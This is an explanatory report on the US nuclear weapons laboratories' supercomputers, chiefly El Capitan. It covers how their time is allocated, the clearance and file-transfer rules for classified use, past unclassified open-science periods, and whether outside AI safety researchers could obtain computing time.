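# Unclassified access to El Capitan and other US nuclear weapons laboratory supercomputers

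## What are the weapons laboratories' supercomputers for?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Three laboratories do most of its scientific work: Lawrence Livermore in California, and Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico. Livermore and Los Alamos design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. Official documents often call the three laboratories the "tri-labs".

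All three laboratories depend on a few supercomputers, which they use mainly to predict how nuclear weapons will behave without detonating one. The best known, El Capitan at Livermore, was the world's fastest from November 2024 until June 2026. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, describes the agency as the world's leading customer for such machines over the past 30 years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

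The weapons programme pays for the machines and sets their priorities. Most of their capacity is on classified networks, which are used for secret work and require a security clearance. Livermore calls its classified network the Secure Computing Facility and its unclassified one the Open Computing Facility, which, despite its name, is not open to the public.

### From test explosions to simulation

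Weapon designers have run computer simulations since the early 1950s, but for forty years they did not have to rely heavily on them. A simulation could suggest a design or show a trend, and an underground nuclear test would then confirm it. Designers often needed several tests to cover all the conditions a weapon might meet. *25 Years of Accomplishments*, the Advanced Simulation and Computing Program's official history, explains that testing allowed designers to get by with fairly simple calculations.

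The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, when it adopted a voluntary moratorium after the end of the Cold War. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate never ratified it.

As nuclear weapons age, their high explosives can degrade chemically and their electronic parts decay. Some warheads have been in service for more than 40 years, well past their planned lifetimes. The laboratories have to report every year on the condition of each type of weapon. They also have to approve replacement parts, some of which are made from different materials or by different methods because the old production processes no longer exist.

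Stockpile stewardship is the programme that keeps the weapons safe and working through simulation and experiment. Physicists build a computer model of what happens inside a detonating weapon. They check it against measurements from past underground tests and from new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, such as X-ray images of implosions. If the model reproduces those measurements well enough, they use it to judge something nobody has tested, such as an aged component or a substitute material.

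Simulating a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of computing. A simulation divides the weapon into small cells and calculates what happens in each one, moment by moment. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Early assessments therefore relied on two-dimensional simulations, but many now rely on three-dimensional ones.

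The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme (ASC) pays for and directs the computers. It began in 1995 under another name, aiming to reach 100 teraflops (100 trillion arithmetic operations per second) within ten years, and did so in 2005. El Capitan is more than 10,000 times faster than that.

The laboratories use their supercomputers to help refurbish old weapons. The B61-12 bomb, for example, is a rebuilt version of a weapon that entered service about 50 years earlier, and the Air Force wanted to carry it on the F-35 fighter. Engineers used simulations from the Advanced Simulation and Computing Program (ASC) to design the fit before the aircraft was available, and later flight tests confirmed the simulations. ASC reports that such projects use a large fraction of its computing. Its history is good evidence of how the machines are used, but it is an anniversary publication, and outsiders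 should not rely on it to judge how well simulation replaces testing.

### Flagships and ordinary clusters

Besides processors, ASC pays for buildings, power, networks, storage, system software and help desks. It also pays manufacturers to develop components that the commercial market would not otherwise supply. *2022 ASC Computing Strategy* (Hoang, Lang and colleagues, 2022) sorts the machines into classes, two of which do most of the computing.

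The flagships, called Advanced Technology Systems, use new and sometimes unproven hardware to run the most demanding simulations. The laboratories spend years adapting their software before each one arrives. A new flagship comes roughly every three years, alternating between California and New Mexico. All three laboratories share it, and once it is on the classified network their staff propose projects, which the weapons programme ranks by its own priorities. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2023) numbers them in sequence: Trinity, Sierra, Crossroads, El Capitan and a fifth machine, now named Mission. Sandia has hosted none of the five but helps to design them. *Crossroads*, by Agelastos, Stroup and colleagues, describes a machine that Sandia designed jointly with Los Alamos and the manufacturer HPE.

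Commodity Technology Systems are the ordinary clusters. They consist mostly of standard parts, run existing weapons codes without disruptive changes, and handle the many simulations that do not need a flagship. The newest is Lynx at Livermore, a second-generation system with 952 nodes and Intel processors, which entered production in June 2026 (Jamison 2026, *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL*). Matt Leininger, a senior computing strategist at Livermore, told Nextgov/FCW that Lynx would handle some classified work and that conventional simulation would be its "bread and butter" (*Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*).

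ASC also buys prototypes to test new designs at a useful scale. One was Astra at Sandia, which in 2018 became the first supercomputer with Arm-designed processors to pass one petaflop.

### Nodes, node-hours, petaflops and precision

A node is a single computer within the supercomputer, with its own processors and memory. One El Capitan node has 512 gigabytes of memory and four AMD MI300A processors, each of which combines conventional processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU).

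The laboratories award time in node-hours. A node-hour is one node used for one hour, so ten nodes running for three hours use 30 node-hours. The job limits in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan* allow an ordinary batch job to use up to 4,150 nodes for 24 hours, or 99,600 node-hours.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists the peak speed of each El Capitan node as 250.8 teraflops, so four nodes have a combined peak of about one petaflop. A node in an ordinary cluster is far slower. Dane, an Intel-based cluster at Livermore, reaches 10.7 petaflops with 1,544 nodes, or about 7 teraflops per node.

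Peak speed is a theoretical maximum. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November, instead uses the speed measured while a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflops on that test, about 64% of the 2.821-exaflop peak listed in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). It scores only 17.41 petaflops, well under 1% of peak, on a second test that depends much more on how fast data can move in and out of memory. Memory speed also limits many weapons codes, which helps explain why Crossroads, a machine of about 30 petaflops with no GPUs, still counts as a flagship. Its designers concentrated on memory speed, and Los Alamos says it has more than five times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, Trinity.

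The last distinction is precision, meaning how many digits the computer keeps for each number. It keeps about 16 significant digits in 64-bit arithmetic (double precision), seven in 32-bit and three in 16-bit. Suppose a program adds 1 to 100,000,000. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 100,000,001. In 32-bit arithmetic it is still 100,000,000, because that is the nearest number the format can represent. A physics simulation may add small changes to large quantities millions of times, so these rounding errors can build up. AI models work well despite such errors, so they can use shorter numbers, on which a chip can usually do many more operations per second.

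A supercomputer's reported speed depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists El Capitan's peak as 2,889 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 3,815 in 32-bit and 18,248 in 16-bit. Venado, a GPU-based machine at Los Alamos, had a reported 10 exaflops (10,000 petaflops) of "AI performance" at its launch. That is about equal to its 2,560 Grace Hopper chips multiplied by the 4 petaflops that Los Alamos lists for each chip's GPU in 8-bit arithmetic, using a shortcut that skips zeros. The figure is therefore of very little use for comparing Venado with El Capitan on a 64-bit simulation. All speeds below are in 64-bit precision.

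Hoang and colleagues saw a problem for the weapons programme because manufacturers were turning towards low-precision chips for machine learning and away from the double-precision arithmetic that scientific computing has historically relied on. The laboratories responded in part by studying how to mix precisions within one simulation.

### The classified machines in late 2026

El Capitan has ranked second on the TOP500 list since June 2026, when the Chinese machine LineShine entered at 2.198 exaflops. The order was the same in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. El Capitan remains the fastest machine in the United States.

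Crossroads is nearing the end of its useful life (Data Center Dynamics, *DOE and National Nuclear Security Administration details upcoming ATS-5 supercomputer*), and Mission will replace it. Venado is not part of the numbered flagship series, but researchers at the NNSA laboratories share it. Los Alamos moved it to a classified network in 2025 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado's processor counts come from Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*.

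| Machine | Laboratory | Size | Network | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2.8 exaflops peak, 1.809 measured | Classified | In service, second on the TOP500 | TOP500 |
| Crossroads | Los Alamos | About 30 petaflops | Classified | In service until Mission replaces it | Data Center Dynamics |
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Grace Hopper and 920 Grace CPU chips | Classified since 2025 | In service | Los Alamos National Laboratory; Data Center Dynamics |
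| Mission | Los Alamos | Three partitions; the simulation partition over 3 times as fast as Crossroads, node for node | Classified | Deliveries planned from November 2026 to September 2027, classified production from March 2028 | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Sierra | Livermore | 125 petaflops peak, about 95 measured | Classified | Shut down in October 2025 | SlashGear; Data Center Dynamics |

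Unlike the earlier flagships, Mission has AI as one of its main purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes three partitions. Ranger has conventional processors for the most complex weapons simulations. Sandstone has GPUs for smaller simulations and for training AI models with more than 500 billion parameters. Starlight, the first due to arrive, links 72 GPUs at a time to run very large models. Los Alamos says that Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space", so none of this AI capacity is for outside researchers.

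#### How many processors El Capitan has

Published counts for El Capitan differ, partly because the machine grew. TOP500's June 2025 list gives 11,039,616 cores, which is 43,808 MI300A processors at 252 cores each, or 10,952 nodes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* gives 44,544 processors, which matches the 87 cabinets of 128 nodes that the machine had at its debut. Lockwood explains in *El Capitan* that the November 2025 benchmark run included an 88th cabinet, probably the original test system. This brings the total to 45,056 processors, close to the 45,000 implied by the core count in the June 2026 ranking. The laboratory now lists 46,080 processors in 11,520 nodes for users of the machine, and rounds this to "over 46,000" in an announcement about awards.

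The peak speeds vary for the same reason. Each processor has a peak of about 62.7 teraflops, so 44,544 of them make 2.79 exaflops and 46,080 make 2.89.

For calculations, 43,808 processors (10,952 nodes) is the cautious choice. It is the lowest of the counts and the number that ran together on a benchmark. It is about 5% below Livermore's current figure, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty over who gets how much time.

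#### Why Livermore retired Sierra

Sierra ran classified simulations for about seven years. It ranked as high as second in the world in 2018 and had slipped to 23rd by the time Livermore shut it down. It still worked, but IBM and Nvidia had stopped making its chips, IBM no longer supported its version of the operating system, and El Capitan, next door, had about 19 times its measured speed for roughly three times the power, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which draws on reporting by Wired.

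Because Sierra had handled secret weapons data, the laboratory had its processors and circuit boards shredded and its flash memory ground to powder, whereas a retired civilian supercomputer can sometimes pass to another owner.

#### The "nearly exclusively" forecast

Bronis de Supinski, the chief technology officer of Livermore's computing centre, said in an interview reported by Data Center Dynamics in 2023 that El Capitan would be used "not quite exclusively but nearly exclusively" for stockpile stewardship, and that a smaller unclassified companion, Tuolumne, would contribute more to other areas of science. The report appeared in the month that installation began, more than a year before El Capitan first appeared in the rankings. De Supinski was well placed to make this forecast, but it doesn't show how the laboratories have divided the time since.

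## Can an outside researcher get time on El Capitan itself?

Outside researchers cannot get time on El Capitan through any open application. Livermore gives accounts only to people with a clearance for nuclear weapons secrets, and the published rules for dividing the machine's time set no share aside for outside or unclassified research. A researcher would need both a clearance and a project approved by the weapons programme.

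### Clearance and accounts

Livermore Computing, the division that runs the laboratory's supercomputers, keeps El Capitan's classified network physically isolated from the unclassified one. The classified network can hold information up to Secret Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of their nuclear material.

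Anyone who wants an account on El Capitan must hold a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for nuclear weapons secrets. Individuals cannot apply for the clearance themselves. The department grants it to people whose employers need them to handle such secrets, so a university researcher would first need a sponsor with classified work to offer.

The clearance makes a person eligible for an account, but Livermore Computing also requires an authorisation from the laboratory service that manages classified accounts, which reviews those accounts every year. The applicant asks to join a security plan that suits their organisation and, once the service agrees, requests an account on the classified machines. Staff of Los Alamos and Sandia fill in an account request form instead. People from outside the three laboratories also need an account on SecureNet, another classified network. New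 users collect their first password in person from a help desk in an area for Q-cleared staff, or receive it by US mail.

Livermore has a procedure for giving users from outside the three laboratories access to its classified network. But that network also holds several ordinary clusters, and an account on it does not come with time on El Capitan.

### Taking an AI model in and bringing results out

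El Capitan already has some of the software a cleared researcher would need to study an open-weight AI model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *LC User Meeting* (Gonsiorowski, 2025), a presentation to Livermore's users, lists it among the machines with an optimised version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for running and training such models. Getting everything else onto the machine would be harder, because it is physically isolated and cannot download anything from the internet. The researcher would have to bring in the model, the test questions and any software that Livermore has not already installed.

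Files enter through the File Interchange Service, which uses a one-way electronic link. The researcher would first download the model to an unclassified machine at Livermore and pack it into a single archive, because the service cannot process a folder. They would then copy the archive to a transfer server, which does not accept connections from off site, even over a virtual private network. A remote user therefore has to log in to a machine inside the laboratory and start the transfer there. According to Livermore Computing's manual, files usually arrive on the classified side within 10 to 15 minutes. Any user of both networks can get permission to send files this way if a computer coordinator approves.

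The model's size matters a little. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, well within the one-way service's capacity of one terabyte. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. The researcher could send it in pieces or use a slower service that can handle three terabytes, in which operators copy the files to magnetic tape and carry the tape across. In an older bulletin, Livermore Computing asked users to send no more than 20 gigabytes at a time, which would have made even the smaller model tedious to move. The manual now sets no limit on the size of a single file.

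Getting results out is much harder. No electronic link leads from the classified network to the unclassified one, so everything leaves on tape, and a derivative classifier reviews each file first. A derivative classifier is someone authorized to decide whether a document contains information that existing guidance treats as classified. The review is necessary because a file made on the classified network may contain weapons data without its author knowing, for example if a program read from the wrong directory or a user pasted the wrong line into a set of notes.

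Livermore also limits who can send files out and what they can send. A user needs annual approval from a division leader or department head for particular kinds of file. The ordinary process accepts only text files, and images and films go through a special one.

Some AI safety studies would fit within these limits better than others. A table of test scores is a short piece of text. The full record of a large evaluation is also text, but it might run to a million model responses, and a classification reviewer would have to confirm that none contained anything secret. Fine-tuned models and the recordings of a model's internal activity that interpretability researchers analyse are large binary files, which the ordinary process does not accept. A researcher might therefore be able to publish a finding but not the material others would need to check it.

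Approval to move a file to the unclassified network does not include approval to publish it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), the form for requesting access, makes authors responsible for a further review under a Department of Energy order before anything leaves the laboratory. In Livermore Computing's *Using El Capitan Systems*, staff also ask users who have relied on pre-release system software to submit manuscripts and data for review before publication. This request is unrelated to secrecy and also applies to the unclassified machines of the same family.

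### Who decides what runs

An account alone does not let a user run jobs. The user also needs a "bank", which holds a project's computing time. Livermore Computing's *Banks and Allocations* says laboratory researchers request banks.

Livermore Computing publishes a list of its machines and the programmes behind each one. El Capitan has only ASC, while Tuolumne, its unclassified companion, has ASC and two others. Being on a classified network does not rule out a second programme, since Bengal, an ordinary cluster on the classified network, has both ASC and M&IC, Livermore's computing programme for the laboratory as a whole.

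*Advanced Technology System Scheduling Governance Model* (Ang, Carnes and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest public account of how ASC divides time on its flagship supercomputers. Its four authors came from the three laboratories and ASC headquarters. It updates the rules in *Capability Compute System Scheduling Governance Model* (Ang, Carnes and colleagues, 2006), which covered an earlier generation of machines.

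Under the 2015 rules, time on a flagship is divided into six-month periods called Advanced Technology Computing Campaigns. As at a large experimental facility, teams propose work and reviewers choose among the proposals. A project normally includes several calculations. A team might start with small runs to check its method, then run a full-size simulation, and then repeat it with a coarser grid or simpler physics to see how much the answer changes.

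Each laboratory has a third of the time and chooses its own candidates for it. The three thirds account for the whole machine, which leaves no fraction for anyone else. When a laboratory ranks its proposals, it considers:

- whether the work contributes to the weapons programme's formal milestones, such as the one in 2025 for getting El Capitan ready for classified use
- whether it supports deliveries for the stockpile
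- whether it improves the programme's ability to predict how weapons behave
- whether it prepares the laboratories for future computers

Reviewers also check that the team has validated its software and that the software can make good use of the machine. An AI safety project would be judged by the same criteria, which do not include general benefit to the public or to science. It might get time if the weapons programme wanted to know whether it could rely on a particular model.

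A project can include three kinds of job. The first is a simulation too demanding for the ordinary clusters. On El Capitan, a batch job that needs more than 4,150 nodes, about 36% of the machine, now requires a special request for dedicated time, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The second is an uncertainty study, which may consist of several thousand smaller jobs, each with slightly different assumptions, that together need more computing than any other machine can supply. The third is work to prepare the weapons codes for new hardware, including testing their performance at large scale.

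The 2006 rules had classified jobs by size instead. Every project had to include at least one job that used 30% or more of the available nodes, and smaller jobs could run only in support of it. The 2015 rules admitted large collections of small jobs in their own right, which is closer to how researchers test AI models, often by running the same model thousands of times on different inputs. Computationally, such a test is much like an uncertainty study, but its purpose is the obstacle to getting time.

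### The committees

Two committees oversee the campaigns. The Advanced Technology Planning Advisory Committee has six members, two from each laboratory. It deals with problems during a campaign and recommends a different split if the programme needs to depart from equal thirds. The Advanced Technology Executive Committee consists of the ASC executive from each laboratory and representatives of the NNSA's ASC office. It approves the final list of projects and how much time each gets, and it can change the list during a campaign to make room for unforeseen critical work.

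Neither committee has a seat for a university, another federal agency or the Department of Energy's civilian science office. In 2006 the advisory committee had nine members and ranked the proposals from all three laboratories together. Since the 2015 revision, each laboratory has ranked its own proposals, so the submitting laboratory must be convinced of an unusual proposal's merit before the executives see it.

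If a laboratory's project fails or finishes early, the laboratory hosting the machine gives the unused time to other waiting campaign projects, not to outsiders.

### The executives' reserve and standby jobs

Two provisions allow work outside the approved projects. The larger reserves 15% of the machine's time each year for the ASC executives to use at their discretion, with each laboratory controlling 5%. Ang and colleagues intended this reserve for urgent, unforeseen needs not already covered by a campaign.

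The executives have some freedom in how they use the reserve. The 2006 rules allowed for pressing work that might not meet their criteria for job size, and deliberately attached no conditions to the reserve, although executives were expected to be ready to justify their choices. The 2015 rules don't repeat that passage. An executive could conceivably approve an AI safety experiment from the reserve, but would have to regard it as an urgent need of the programme.

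The other provision, standby, is meant to keep idle nodes busy. Each laboratory manages a bank of standby time. Standby jobs run until a campaign job needs the nodes, and they may get a chance to save their progress first. Standby is available on El Capitan today, where Livermore Computing gives these jobs the lowest priority and lets any job scheduled later displace them.

Standby would suit many AI experiments. A researcher can split an evaluation into thousands of short, independent pieces, so an interruption would lose only the piece that was running. But the user would still need an account on the classified network and a laboratory willing to let the work run.

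### How many node-hours are at stake

Even a small percentage of El Capitan's capacity is a lot of computing time. At the cautious count of 10,952 nodes, running 8,760 hours a year, the machine has about 96 million node-hours a year. The table applies the 2015 rules to that figure. Ang and colleagues do not specify whether the laboratories' thirds apply before or after the reserve is subtracted, so the calculation subtracts the reserve first.

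| Part of El Capitan's year | Share | Node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | 100% | 96 million |
| Executives' reserve | 15% | 14.4 million |
| Each laboratory's part of the reserve | 5% | 4.8 million |
| Each laboratory's campaign time | 28.3% | 27.2 million |
| Each laboratory's time in one six-month campaign | 14.2% | 13.6 million |

The 13.6 million node-hours that a laboratory receives in one campaign would be enough for about 136 of the largest ordinary batch jobs.

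The weapons programme reserves more computing time on El Capitan for its own emergencies than Tuolumne, the unclassified companion, could supply in total. With Livermore's current figure of 11,520 nodes, El Capitan could supply about 101 million node-hours a year, of which the reserve takes about 15 million. Tuolumne could supply roughly 10 million if it never stopped.

These are all upper limits, since no supercomputer runs every hour of the year. The 2015 rules also let the host laboratory take the machine for maintenance, upgrades and work on its system software.

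### Whether the 2015 rules still apply

The rules are nine years older than El Capitan, which passed its acceptance tests in October 2024, but the campaign system is clearly still in use. In March 2025, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025), in *El Capitan Systems*, told Livermore's users that the machine would begin moving to the classified network on 17 March. Users could explore it during campaign 19 but were not promised time for production work, which would start with campaign 20 in September. Gonsiorowski reported El Capitan in campaign 20 in October 2025, and in campaign 21 by 25 March 2026 (Gonsiorowski 2026, *LC User Meeting*). These dates fit a six-month cycle. If it has held, campaign 22 began around September 2026.

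It is much less clear that the details are the same. Livermore Computing's *ASC Policies* still listed the governance model in December 2025, which suggests that the laboratory had not withdrawn it. But LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), the two Livermore staff who certified the machine, wrote in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* that El Capitan was using a new campaign process. They wrote that it was meant to give "regular customers" a "lower-overhead" way to get time, and that ASC's leadership had agreed to it. The NNSA and the laboratories do not appear to have published the new process.

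The equal thirds, the 15% reserve and the two committees may therefore have changed. The reserve has been stable so far, since the 2015 rules kept both its size and its division from 2006. Less paperwork for regular customers would mostly help people who already use the flagships, and the description contains no sign of a way in for new users. The node-hours in the table show what the last published rules would imply for El Capitan, not how the laboratories have actually divided it.

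Livermore's older *Policies for Expedited Priority Runs on LLNL ASC Platforms* ranks requests for large or urgent runs on the lab's ASC machines in seven levels. Campaign projects come first, followed by milestone runs for stockpile stewardship or for the university centres that ASC funds. "Big science" calculations are fourth, and "all other runs" are last. The document is undated and uses the 2006 name for campaigns, so it is a poor guide to El Capitan. It shows that university researchers could rank high when the weapons programme was paying for their work, but it covers Livermore's ASC systems generally, some of which are unclassified.

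### Is outside access really zero?

The published rules set aside no share of El Capitan for outside researchers, but some outside work may still have run on it. The usage records that would show whether any has are not public. Under the 2015 rules, the host laboratory reports to the two committees each month on how much time every project has used, and briefs NNSA headquarters once a year on the simulations.

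A few routes remain open in principle, though each would require someone inside the weapons programme to want the work done. The 2015 rules govern projects and do not specify who must employ the people working on them, so a cleared academic could join a laboratory's team. An executive could also draw on the reserve, or a laboratory could let a collaborator use standby time.

There is one documented plan for publishable work after the move. In March 2025 England and colleagues listed the machine's first tasks on the classified network, including finishing entries for the Gordon Bell Prize by the 15 April deadline. The prize is an annual award for achievements in supercomputing, and its finalists publish their results. These entries were probably left over from the months before the move, when El Capitan was running unclassified work, so they are weak evidence of continuing access. But they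 show that El Capitan is not limited to secret calculations while on the classified network.

The available accounts otherwise describe weapons work. NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025) reported in August that Livermore's designers had been using El Capitan for the annual assessment of the stockpile since its move in late March. They had completed sets of three-dimensional simulations at medium resolution and several more at high resolution. Users had been promised only exploratory use during this period, so the weapons programme had found urgent uses for the machine before regular production began. The newsletter gives no node-hours, and because it covers the programme's successes, it would be unlikely to mention a small outside project.

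An outside researcher planning a project can sensibly assume they will get no time on El Capitan. It is unproven that outsiders have never had any, though, and even a small share could matter because the machine is so big. One per cent of its year is about 960,000 node-hours, nearly a tenth of what Tuolumne could supply in a year. A laboratory could give a collaborator that much time without the public learning of it, although the results would still have to pass a classification review and leave on tape.

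## Were these machines ever open to unclassified research?

Several of these machines were briefly open to unclassified research, mostly by people the laboratories already knew. They spent their first months on an unclassified network before moving to the classified one. The laboratories call this an open science period, or sometimes "early science". Researchers used it to simulate earthquakes, cancer proteins and turbulence, and published their results. The laboratories don't mention any open call for proposals in their accounts of these periods.

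### Why a flagship starts on the unclassified network

In the talk *Sierra*, Neely (2019), a manager in Livermore's weapons simulation programme, described early science as the time when "friendly users" help to test a new flagship system. They had to put up with unfinished software, random hardware failures and restarts without warning, but in return they sometimes had the whole machine to themselves for as long as they could keep it running.

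Faults are easier to fix while a machine is on an unclassified network because the laboratory can show the manufacturer what went wrong. Los Alamos and Sandia replaced Trinity's job-scheduling software in 2017 and tested the new version while half of the machine was still on the open network. This let them easily send log files to the suppliers, which sped up diagnosis, according to *Trinity*, by Hemmert, Moore and colleagues. In insideHPC's *LANL Adds Capacity to Trinity Supercomputer for Stockpile Stewardship* (2017), Jim Lujan, Trinity's project director, called finding the remaining faults the main benefit of open science. The NNSA gave a similar reason in R&D World's *NNSA Sequoia Supercomputer Transitions to Classified Work* (2013) for the early unclassified work on Sequoia, Livermore's flagship before Sierra.

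Some of the work on the "open" machine was the weapons programme's own. Before certifying El Capitan for the classified network, Livermore had to demonstrate at least three of the programme's unclassified codes on it. LeGendre and Bertsch report that the three highlights were two simulations of fluid instabilities and a wind tunnel simulation that used 4,096 nodes.

The host laboratories choose the projects. Eight teams got time in Trinity's second open period. Hemmert and colleagues identify only some of them, all from the three weapons laboratories. On Sequoia, Livermore favoured a few fields, including seismology and laser physics. It also picked a simulation of the human heart, partly because the public would understand why it was useful, according to McCoy, Clouse and Neely in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*.

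When the machine moves, users without a clearance lose access and may also lose files. On 13 March 2025, four days before El Capitan's move began, England and colleagues told users that one of its file systems would be empty after the move. Anyone who wanted to keep results stored there had to copy them elsewhere first.

Los Alamos National Laboratory had always planned to put Venado on its secure network, according to the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025).

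| Machine | Unclassified use | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | 2012 to early 2013 | About a year, including installation | R&D World |
| Trinity, first half | 12 February to 8 April 2016 | 8 weeks | insideHPC |
| Trinity, second half | 8 February to the end of May 2017 | 16 weeks | insideHPC; Hemmert and colleagues |
| Sierra | About 1 March 2018 to 20 January 2019 | Nearly 11 months | Neely |
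| Venado | April 2024 to about May 2025 | About a year | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| El Capitan | 18 November 2024 to 17 March 2025 | 17 weeks from its debut in the rankings | TOP500; England and colleagues |

Sources give different dates for Trinity's first half. *Status of Trinity and Crossroads Systems* (Archer, Lujan et al., 2017) dates the period to January to March 2016. The table uses insideHPC's timeline because it is later and gives exact days. By either account, the period lasted at most about three months.

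### Sequoia, Trinity and Sierra

Some of Sequoia's circuit boards arrived with bent pins, and paint from the cooling pumps flaked into the water running through its racks and took weeks to flush out. While Livermore's staff were still integrating the machine, they could run problems across Sequoia and Vulcan, a smaller unclassified machine of the same design. One team used all 1,572,864 of Sequoia's cores to simulate powerful lasers striking plasma, which matters for fusion experiments. Los Alamos staff simulated turbulence, and Sandia staff studied the metal tantalum.

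The heart code, Cardioid, was a joint project with IBM. McCoy and colleagues write that it modelled hundreds of heartbeats in a single run, while earlier simulations had modelled a few. Cardioid was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, and its development continued on Vulcan after Sequoia became classified.

At least one university group probably got time on Sequoia as well. Stanford's Center for Turbulence Research set a record by using a supercomputer with more than a million cores, according to a news listing that accompanies *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*. Sequoia was the first machine with that many cores.

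Trinity's open periods were shorter, and some of the science, though unclassified, was close to weapons work. *LAMMPS Project Report for the Trinity KNL Open Science Period*, by Moore, Thompson and Wood, describes simulations of shock waves in two high explosives, HNS and RDX. Other teams modelled plasmas and the movement of radiation through a city. *Open Science on Trinity's Knights Landing Partition* (2018) analysed records of every job from the open period to find out how people request time on such a machine.

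Sierra's early users included a Livermore team that simulated a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco. The simulation ran as fast on 256 nodes, or 6% of the machine, as on 8,192 nodes of Cori, a civilian supercomputer at Berkeley. A joint project of the Department of Energy and the National Cancer Institute modelled how RAS, a protein involved in many cancers, behaves on a cell membrane. Other groups calculated the lifetime of the neutron and simulated turbulence.

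### Did Crossroads have an open period?

Crossroads probably never had an open period for unclassified research. Los Alamos and Sandia do not appear to have announced one. Archer and colleagues described Trinity's open periods in 2017 but mentioned none in their plans for Crossroads. The first phase of Crossroads, a 2,600-node system called Tycho, was due to begin classified use within months of its installation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory installs first phase of Crossroads supercomputer*. Los Alamos also gave code developers Rocinante, a small unclassified machine of the same design. That would have let them do some of the preparation that had required an open period on earlier flagships.

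### El Capitan's 119 days

El Capitan first appeared in the TOP500 on 18 November 2024 and began moving to the classified network 119 days later, on 17 March 2025. If the machine lasts seven years, roughly as long as Sierra did, that period will be about 4.7% of its life.

The count could arguably start earlier. LeGendre and Bertsch write that administrators got access in June 2024 and that the first users followed, on the unclassified network. Counting from 1 June gives 289 days, or about 11% of seven years. Neely's dates for Sierra, which also start when the machine was first switched on, give a share of about 12%. But Livermore did not accept El Capitan from its manufacturer until October, so much of the extra time went to installation and testing.

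There is also a case for counting the period before the move from a later date. LeGendre and Bertsch's count of jobs run before the move covers only 1 January to 16 March 2025, which is 75 days, or about 3% of seven years. Livermore did not formally dedicate the machine until 9 January, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer El Capitan goes online*.

At the cautious count of 10,952 nodes, the 119-day window provided about 31 million node-hours, as much as Tuolumne could supply in three years of continuous running. The science teams got less than that because testing and the weapons programme's own codes took part of the time. Livermore does not appear to have published how the time was divided.

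### The tsunami study

The best-known result from El Capitan's period of unclassified use is a tsunami forecasting method developed by researchers at Livermore, the University of Texas at Austin and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. It won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize. Most of the computing for the forecast itself, however, took place on a different machine.

The study concerns the Cascadia subduction zone, a 1,000-kilometre fault off the coast between northern California and British Columbia. Its last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more was in about 1700, and the next could send a tsunami ashore within minutes. Most warning systems estimate an earthquake's size and location from seismic waves, then rely on simplified or precomputed scenarios. Their warnings can be badly wrong. After an earthquake near Cape Mendocino in 2024, five million people received evacuation alerts for a tsunami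 that never came.

Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, instead use readings from pressure sensors on the seafloor. Their program estimates from these how the seafloor moved, then predicts the height of the waves, with a margin of uncertainty. The first step is the hard one, since it must estimate about a billion unknowns (the motion at 2.4 million points, once a second for seven minutes) from 252,000 readings supplied by 600 sensors. The usual method would repeat the full wave simulation so many times that it would take about 50 years on 512 GPUs.

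The researchers avoided this by using the fact that the physics does not change over time. If a patch of seafloor jolts upwards 200 seconds into the earthquake instead of 10, a sensor records the same pattern of pressure 190 seconds later. The team therefore needed just one simulation for each sensor, which traces the waves back from the sensor to the seafloor, and one for each of the 21 places where they wanted a forecast. These 621 simulations took 538 hours on 512 GPUs.

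The team did this work in advance and stored the results. When an earthquake happens, the program only has to combine the stored results with the new readings. It infers the seafloor's motion in under 0.2 seconds on 512 GPUs. A single GPU can forecast just the wave heights in less than a millisecond.

All of these steps ran on Perlmutter, an unclassified supercomputer at the Department of Energy's civilian computing centre in Berkeley. Henneking and colleagues used El Capitan to test whether the wave simulation would still run efficiently at a much larger scale. They started with 340 of its processors and doubled the number repeatedly up to 43,520. The largest problem had 55.5 trillion unknowns, a record for this type of simulation, and ran at 92% of the ideal efficiency. They timed only ten steps of each simulation, after ten warm-up steps, whereas simulating a full Cascadia earthquake takes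 at least about 10,000.

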